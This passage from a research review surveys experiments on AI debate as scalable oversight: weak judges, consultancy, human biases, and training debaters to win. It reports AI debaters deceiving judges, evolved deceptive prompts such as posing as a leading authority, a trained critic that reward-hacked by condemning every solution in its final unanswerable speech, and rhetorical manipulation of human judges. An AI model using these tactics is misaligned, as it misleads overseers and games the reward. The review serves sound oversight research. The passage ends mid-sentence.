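One reader of the June post pointed out that each judge came from the same family of models as its critic. Such a judge might understand the critic unusually well, which would exaggerate the benefit, or might share the critic's blind spots, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots more likely and said they would test judges from other families.

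A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly split. Consultancy makes judges agree too often, so debate could score better even if neither protocol helped the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. For example, when half of the solutions are correct, a judge who guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 by calling half of them correct, but only about 0.40 by calling 90% of them correct.

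Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and calculated its effect. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, a judge that guessed, but said "correct" as often as the real judge did in each setting, would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. This bias could explain about one point of a 14-point gain. They also tried Youden's *J*, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, which is zero for a judge that guesses, however often it says "correct". Debate's advantage remained significant in the same five rows.

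Ordinary accuracy also rose in those rows, but by less: about 11 points for both puzzle pairs, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on programming, 5.0 for gpt-oss on mathematics, and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics.

The same commenter's more serious objection is that neither AI in this format has to defend a falsehood or gains by deceiving the judge, so it resembles "a scaffolded grader", a grading model with extra help, more than a debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format isn't adversarial, but argued that it is the fairest match for open consultancy. They said they want to train models in both this format and a zero-sum one. In their planned reward scheme, the two AIs compete for reward when they disagree, earn nothing when they agree, and both lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

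The results are good evidence that a weaker judge can use fallible criticism offered in good faith. Because of the objection, however, they provide little evidence about a critic that is trying to win with a misleading argument.

### When a little checking makes things worse

Telling a judge to check claims isn't enough if the judge checks the wrong ones. A small experiment with Llama models shows how this can happen. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model debated each of 106 questions about three invented worlds three times. The judge couldn't read the page-long descriptions of the worlds that the debaters had, and in one version it was also weaker than the debaters. It could ask a limited number of factual questions of another copy of the debaters' model, which had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

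| Questions allowed | Dishonest side beat the 70-billion judge | Dishonest side beat the 8-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | not tested |

With two questions, the larger judge's errors rose from about 6 in 318 debates to about 30. In roughly 60% of the verdicts that checking turned from right to wrong, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had called it false. These errors are largely the fact-checker's fault. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention disputes, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it said no.

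The smaller judge's mistakes are more relevant to debate. In about 80% of its spoiled verdicts, the judge first asked about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the statement, and the judge then decided that the dishonest debater was more trustworthy. A debater can exploit this by including true but irrelevant statements in a bad argument.

The debaters were the same in both columns, so the table also shows the effect of using a weaker judge, whose error rate without any checking was almost ten times as high. It doesn't show how much the debates helped, because neither judge was tested on how well it could guess from the question alone. The larger judge was right 98% of the time about worlds it had never read about, so some of the wrong answers may simply have sounded implausible.

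### Asking the AIs to settle it themselves

If a judge is too weak to settle an argument between experts, the experts might do better to resolve it first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 very hard multiple-choice questions from GPQA, the broader SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, two strong models had independently given different answers, one of them right.

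In the debate version, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, both models tried to find the truth. At each turn they looked for the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stopped when they agreed. A much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, gave the final verdict.

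| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The judge was right 19.6% of the time unaided, and most of the improvement with debate comes from seeing a shortlist of two answers. Choosing between the two at random would be right half the time. On average, judges in these debates did no better than that, and on Humanity's Last Exam they were right only 33–44% of the time. They did better when the two models made their cases without replying to each other. This is one of the clearest signs that a debate can be too hard for its judge.

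Whether cooperation beat debate depended on the judge's strength. Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength, including GPT-4, on questions where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed. Disagreement resolution, the cooperative method, led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from the conflict itself. In their mathematical version of the argument, a debate's verdict approaches chance as the judge's ability falls to zero, while an agreement between two well-calibrated experts is still right more often than not.

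The method's drawback is that the judge hardly does anything. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. If both models had settled on the same mistake or convenient lie, nothing would have stopped them. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and say that debate would be similarly vulnerable if they weren't. That comparison underrates the difference in incentives, because a debater at least gains by exposing the other's lie. Disagreement resolution looks useful for getting answers from models that people already trust, but poorly suited to finding out whether to trust them.

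### Plotting judges and debaters against general ability

Most of these experiments compare a few models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used 13 in the debate experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and looked for a trend. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

Each model then served both as a debater and as a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and the main results come from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit false answers from models. These questions involve no text hidden from the judge. The judge won if it chose the correct answer, and otherwise the debaters won. Engels and colleagues used the share of wins for every pairing to give each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and plotted both against general ability.

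Engels and colleagues expect a plot of skill against general ability to have three parts: a flat stretch where models are too weak to play at all, a rising line where more ability means more skill, and another flat stretch where the game is so easy that extra ability no longer helps. In debate, the judges' line rose and the debaters' line stayed flat. More capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were no more likely to lead the judge to the wrong answer. Engels and colleagues say this is what one would expect when the debaters oppose each other, because a more skilful liar also faces a more skilful opponent and the improvements cancel out.

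Taken literally, this means a given judge does no worse as the debaters get stronger, which is good for debate. The same pattern appeared on the logic puzzles and on QuALITY, where the judge couldn't read the story. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, both lines were mostly flat. However, each task had only twenty questions, and nobody had trained the models to win debates.

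Engels and colleagues also used the lines to predict how well debate would work across a gap of 400 Arena points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. They allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 72% chance each would both succeed about 52% of the time. They estimate that debate would have a 51.7% chance of success with the best number of stages.

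That is almost no better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the tested models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 Arena points and no judge faced debaters more than 274 points stronger. It assumes that both lines continue straight beyond that range and that success at one stage doesn't depend on what happened at another.

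### As the gap widens

Most of the evidence on a wider capability gap between debaters and judge comes from using weaker judges, and it is discouraging. Gemma 7B did worse as a judge with debate than alone, the judges in Jiang and colleagues did no better than chance, and the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* states a similar result. It matters more what happens when the debaters improve and the judge stays the same. Engels and colleagues found no trend in that case, and Kenton and colleagues found a weak positive one, both using models with no training in debate.

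The two conditions in Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate's benefit could first rise and then fall as debaters improve. When debaters and judge are equally able, the critic finds no flaws that the judge would miss, and the debate may only distract, as it seems to have done when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged itself. A stronger critic finds flaws that the judge can't find alone, but its objections may become harder to follow, and a judge who can't follow them has to trust one side without checking its argument. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the underlying problem, which is that as tasks get larger and harder to inspect, what persuades a non-expert differs more from what is good.

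The task probably affects where that decline would begin as much as the gap does. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 percentage points behind its critic at solving the visual puzzles, yet it gained more than most judges from debate. The critic could point to a square in the grid that broke the rule, and the judge could look at it. Objections to a research plan or a long physics argument are seldom so easy to check.

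## Experiments with human judges and their biases

People judged debates well in the hidden-story experiments, with 84% accuracy in Michael and colleagues' study and 88% in Khan and colleagues'. But few people have strong feelings about a character in a story they haven't read. People who supervise AI will often have an opinion before the debate begins, and they have habits of thought that a debater can exploit. The opposing debater can object, but this helps only if the judge understands the objection and takes it into account.

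### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged 121 claims that were narrower than these general views. For example, believing that masks work doesn't tell a judge whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with scientific references, argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question them. The table shows how often judges were right before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

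| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Much of the difference comes from judges who were right at the start. Judges who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when a consultant argued for it. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy wasn't statistically significant for sceptics.

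Debate was less successful at correcting confident errors. It corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only a third of those they had given with high confidence. Judges also remained overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50%". Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so their evidence about people comes from a single subject.

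In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific topics that few people know well, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

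In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the country had funded research into such flights and found them unviable. The honest debater pointed to Concorde, which was already flying passengers. The dishonest one argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Neither debater had a source text or verified quotes, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

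Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, 38 (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant changed more minds than the debate did, but about equally in both directions. It also raised average confidence more, from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% in debate.

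The final score of 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than guessing, and with 92 judges that difference could easily be due to chance. So could the gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy. The judges began below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues had written plausible false statements and made sure that about half the judges held the wrong general belief, for example that nobody has built a working supersonic airliner. After the debate, judges with the wrong belief were still right only 44% of the time.

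The judges' switches are better evidence than the final score. Of those who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing again, the second group would have switched at least as readily as the first. The debate helped these judges, though many were still wrong afterwards.

### AI judges and groups of judges

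Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, which already knew much more about the topics. The table leaves out two small open models whose accuracy also fell, though not significantly.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
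| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no (*p* = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

A judge that already knows the facts learns little from a debate, and half of what it reads argues for doubting those facts. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, dropped to chance. Results were also mixed when Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

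The best human results came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With a plain majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The latter figure is roughly what we would expect, since three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time produce a correct majority about 62% of the time. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

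Discussion among AI judges gave weak evidence that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing a narrow majority to hold one general belief and the rest to hold the opposite one. The judges read the debate and then discussed it. On panels of three, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern, but panels that mixed models showed the reverse.

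This is weak evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, the copies told to believe something false may simply have followed that instruction more rigidly. The discussion also took place after the debate, among judges who gained nothing by exposing each other's mistakes. The result is better evidence for the warning in the jury proposal about judges who make the same errors.

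### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

When debaters are assigned sides, judges can't tell which answer the AI would have given if asked. In practice, a supervisor has often already seen the AI's answer and knows that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*, named after the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

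Each of 106 freelancers received 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from or into Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

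People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Each participant did about 16 hours of research but scored no better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer unread. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. One participant said that nothing they found "specifically disputed" the AI's answer. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to point a non-expert to GPT-4's mistakes.

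An opponent might help here, because it has a reason to find evidence the participant missed. Recchia and colleagues didn't test a debate with replies, but in a smaller preliminary experiment they gave some people a one-off argument for each answer. These people, who could also chat with GPT-3.5, were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could only chat with it and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone.

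The same comparison is a problem for the two studies that favour debate, because their consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues were right about 80% of the time on average when they had no belief instructions and no debate. A person who asked one of them and believed the answer would have done much better than the people who judged debates. Simply trusting an AI can't catch its lies, but a supervisor who switches from trust to debate may lose accuracy while the AI is honest. When they wrote, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges beat a frontier model that argued for its own preferred answer.

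### Adding rhetoric to one side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway a human judge during a debate. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often suspected. The judges hadn't read the story. Each AI presented some facts, made its argument, and then gave a rebuttal.

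Liu and colleagues wrote one ordinary debate per story and 64 altered versions in which one side used a manipulative style:

- **Anchoring** meant returning to a fact from the opening as the standard for judging everything else.
- **Jargon** meant dressing up ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language, such as "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Fallacies** included inferring from a single lost temper that a suspect was capable of the crime.
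- **Verbosity** meant making the argument longer by adding another reason and more facts.

Each style appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and on the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

When the first speaker used a manipulative style, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average shift towards the side using a manipulative style was half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone, since only about 75 people saw each style. There was no sign that one style worked better than another.

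The effect depended on which speaker used the manipulative style. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of judges already sided with the first speaker, so the style didn't help that speaker. When the second speaker used it, the vote shifted by about 21 percentage points. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the 70.8% figure is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. They rewrote the rest until those passed too. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points are weak evidence of how much a typical piece of jargon sways people. They are more relevant to an AI that tries out many drafts on a model judge and keeps the ones that persuade it, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

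A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the manipulation. When Liu and colleagues altered one side's speeches, they left the other side's as they were in the ordinary debate, so nobody pointed out that a single outburst proves little or that the technical language added no evidence. A live opponent could have done both, though mere length is harder to rebut. In the verbosity condition, the longer argument also contained an extra relevant reason, and a judge who gives weight to that reason isn't necessarily biased. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to unanswered rhetoric in an otherwise adversarial debate, but not how much of the effect would remain if the opponent could reply.

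Judges seldom recognised the manipulation. They reported bias in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the ordinary ones, and only 30% of those who judged altered debates correctly named the manipulated side. Those who did voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at identifying the culprit, perhaps because the manipulated side was telling the truth half the time.

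Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order, but each story used only one order, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. With only four stories, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by preparing every debate in both orders.

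### Whether truth persuades better than falsehood

Rhetoric would matter less if people were generally easier to persuade of true claims than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured this truth advantage with a single persuader and no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than an exact model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed some of their answers with an adviser assigned to defend a particular answer.

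In the last of four experiments, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5. The table shows how often the adviser changed the participant's mind in the final conversation, which always began with the two disagreeing.

| Adviser | Arguing for the true answer | Arguing for the false answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |

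GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers, by 13 points for true answers and 30 points for false ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the truth advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive. The data are too limited to establish this, since the two differences in the last column did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.27) and GPT-5's truth advantage narrowly missed significance.

Some of the human truth advantage may also come from people being bad at arguing for what they don't believe. Human advisers did worst when defending a false answer they had rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they had originally chosen that false answer. By contrast, GPT-5 never gave up its assigned position in 702 conversations, although the older GPT-4.5 sometimes did in earlier experiments. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long as people's, and *AI out-persuades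 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links AI's advantage over expert persuaders to the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation.

The truth advantage depended on how sure people were beforehand. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth advantage for AI advisers was about 1 point when participants were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points when they were 90% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were confident and right, and so resisted the false argument. This is discouraging for oversight, because supervisors most need help with questions they don't already have a well-founded opinion about. In one experiment, the advantage also disappeared when the AI stated an answer without discussing it, so the conversation seems to help people notice weak arguments.

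In one experiment, participants who weren't told the correct answers didn't learn to distrust an unreliable AI. An AI that had been wrong in four consecutive conversations persuaded them in the fifth 89% of the time, compared with 90% for an AI that had been right in all four. Telling participants the correct answers after each conversation made them more sceptical of the unreliable AI, but a supervisor working beyond their own knowledge will rarely have those answers.

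These results fit Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, whereas in Khan and colleagues' debates accuracy rose with persuasiveness. Jones and colleagues therefore show how large an effect an opposing debater would have to counteract, and they recommend trying debate on questions like theirs.

### Accuracy can rise while manipulation pays

The studies that favour debate compare judges with and without an opposing argument. Liu and colleagues compare two debates that differ in one side's style. A protocol can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. Suppose judges are right 50% of the time without help and 65% of the time after a plain debate, and a manipulative style shifts their accuracy by 9 points in favour of whichever side uses it. If the wrong side uses it, judges would be right 56% of the time, which is better than with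 no help but worse than after a plain debate.

| | Dishonest side argues plainly | Dishonest side manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest side argues plainly** | judge right 65% | judge right 56% |
| **Honest side manipulates** | judge right 74% | judge right 65% |

Debate improves on the unaided judge in every cell. But each side gains 9 points by manipulating, whatever the other side does, so training that rewards wins would teach both to manipulate. If the effects cancel out exactly, as they do here, accuracy returns to 65%, and an experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss the problem. The judge would still be reading two manipulative arguments instead of two plain ones, and the same habits could mislead people wherever the AI has no opponent.

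The effects might not cancel out. Under a word limit, jargon and repetition leave less room for evidence, and the honest side probably has more good evidence to lose. But an honest debater who can expose a fallacy may make it count against the side that used it. Liu and colleagues couldn't observe this, because the opposing debaters in their study never replied to the altered speeches.

How much rhetoric can sway judges also depends on the material. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters scientific references, and many of the errors in Carro and colleagues' study came from gaps in knowledge that a debater could fill by mentioning something like Concorde. The detective stories contained clues that pointed in several directions, and judges of the ordinary debates found the culprit only 37 times out of 72. In one story about a stolen necklace, the dishonest side could point to a colonel's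 large coat pockets, while the real clue was the marks of a guest's heels in the carpet. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence named the right person, compared with 4 of the other 16.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in one study but not in the other. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Giving confident people more votes produced the best human results, but it could therefore backfire when a persuasive but wrong case made them confident.

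Liu and colleagues told their AIs which styles to use, so their experiment doesn't show that a debater rewarded only for winning would discover such tactics without instruction.

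## Experiments that train debaters to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments have used existing models without training them to debate. The results show how a judge copes with the arguments these models already make, but not which arguments they would learn to make if they were rewarded for winning.

Best-of-N, which Khan and colleagues used, only partly optimizes debaters to win, because it can only choose among drafts the model already writes. Suppose a model uses some trick in one draft out of 10,000. A debater choosing among 32 drafts will have the trick available about 0.3% of the time. A training run of 50,000 debates will produce it about five times, and each time it wins, the model becomes more likely to use it again. By the end of training, the trick may appear in every debate. Training is therefore the best test of which strategies,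 honest or dishonest, a debate's rules reward.

### Learning to argue for an assigned answer

The earliest of these experiments used two-option questions from QuALITY and made debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time. Ansh Radhakrishnan described one in a 2023 Anthropic progress update and found no significant improvement in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an improvement.

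Llama 3 8B, a small open model, first learned to imitate the debates that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had collected. The model then debated copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training, which didn't use the answer key, made the model more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the answer the model was defending.

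Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge. The ordinary version was too easy to persuade. It agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 new questions. Consultants also became more persuasive with training. The judge agreed with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

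Training also increased the number of words the debater quoted from the story by 96%. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. Versions of the debater that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, so they had probably learned to exploit quirks of the trained judge.

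Replies to the opponent contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with pairs of consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches:

| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points came from hearing both sides. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side can reply, as after two-round debates. As in the earlier studies with hidden stories, the judge benefited mainly from the evidence the two sides found.

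### Evolving more persuasive instructions

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the models unchanged and evolved their prompts. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, including rationality, authority, flattery and deception. Models using these prompts debated each other about QuALITY stories for 20 generations. After each generation, Reedi and colleagues discarded the less persuasive half of the prompts in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. In one style, deliberately inept persuasion, they discarded the more persuasive half instead.

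In a test on ten questions, verdicts were more accurate when the debaters' prompts were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.89. That correlation includes all seven prompt styles, so the prompts that ask for inept debating may account for much of it. A debater told to be incoherent will lose debates and deprive the judge of evidence.

In one run, rational prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The original deceptive prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". The most successful prompts that evolved from these mostly told the debater to pose as a leading authority and stress that experts agreed. Two generations are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows how accuracy could stop rising if honest methods stop improving before dishonest ones do. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because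 it can encourage deception.

They also evolved prompts to help the judge find the right answer. These prompts often lost more accuracy on new questions than the persuasive ones did, by as much as 13.9 points, but that figure comes from evolving prompts on only three questions. With 100 questions, the persuasive prompts did about 3 points better with the largest model and 1.6 points worse with the middle-sized one.

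### Training the answer as well as the argument

When experimenters assign the debaters' answers, training can improve only the arguments. In the proposer-critic format, the proposer chooses its own answer, so an experiment can test whether training on debates improves the answers, mainly by measuring the proposer's accuracy.

One small experiment with competition mathematics used Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic responded again. For comparison, the experimenters trained some proposers with the judge but no critic, and others with the true answers as the reward.

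The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the true answers, which was the order the experimenters had hoped for.

However, the judge became much less accurate in the longer debates after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same problem developed more slowly when Qwen3-30B was the judge.

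The experimenters ran each version only once and put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and that the experimenters had weakened it by limiting how much it could write. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to write shorter solutions.

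The critic's behaviour is still informative because the rules encouraged it. The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and nobody could reply to its final speech. Possible remedies include penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless objection and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time.

### Imitating training with many drafts

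Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper approximation to training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). The method applies best-of-N to both players. The critic searches for the critique that most damages a solution, and the proposer searches for the solution that best withstands criticism.

In this invented example, a proposer has written two solutions, and a critic has written two critiques of each. The numbers are the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

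| | Wrong solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After first critique | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After second critique | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average over both critiques | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After the most damaging critique | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Without a critic, the proposer picks the wrong solution because the judge prefers it. An ordinary critic is equally likely to use either critique, which gives the correct solution an expected score of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45, so the proposer picks the correct one. Optimising the critic widens this gap but doesn't change the choice. In other cases, optimisation can do harm. If the two critiques left the correct solution with scores of 0.90 and 0.10, its average with an ordinary critic would be 0.50 and the proposer would still pick it. An optimised critic would use the most damaging critique, which would lower the score to 0.10,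 so the proposer would switch to the wrong solution.

Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This comes to more than 50,000 pieces of text and costs about $500 per question. The group could then calculate the effect of different amounts of optimisation without generating anything new. If a proposer draws *n* times from *N* solutions, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge likes best, it ends up with the solution ranked *r*th from the bottom with probability

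$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10, and 33% when *n* is 20.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated before a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, on 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong. The questions included programming problems, visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. On the programming problems, optimising the proposer without a critic increased the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, the proposer gained about 20 points even without a critic, and a rebuttal also helped. On the Lean proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal made the proposer less accurate.

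Debate also uses more text, which might explain the benefit. To test this, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer extra thinking as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and the puzzles, but worse on the Lean proofs.

Optimising the critic made almost no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, where stronger critiques more often included an input on which the program failed. One problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weaker critique tried several small cases, wrongly concluded that the proposer's formula passed them all, and left the judge 59% confident in it. A stronger critique found a case where the formula gives 6 and said that the right answer was 4, and the judge's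 confidence fell to zero. The critique was right that the formula failed, but the correct answer for that case is 5.

The experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from optimising the critic. A follow-up analysis of the same data found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added little, except in the programming debates with rebuttals. That suggests much of the benefit comes from a less noisy reward. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't show what happens when a model learns one trick that works on every question.

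### A full training run at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment in which a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. The judge never changed, so the capability gap between the two widened during training.

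Both players could reason privately. The judge read the proposer's solution and a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and then gave eight independent verdicts. Each player's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. Kenton and colleagues compared this setup with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers.

| Source of reward | Proposer's peak accuracy on new problems |
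|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how much a perfect judge could achieve. Using the unrounded figures, debate closed this share of the gap:

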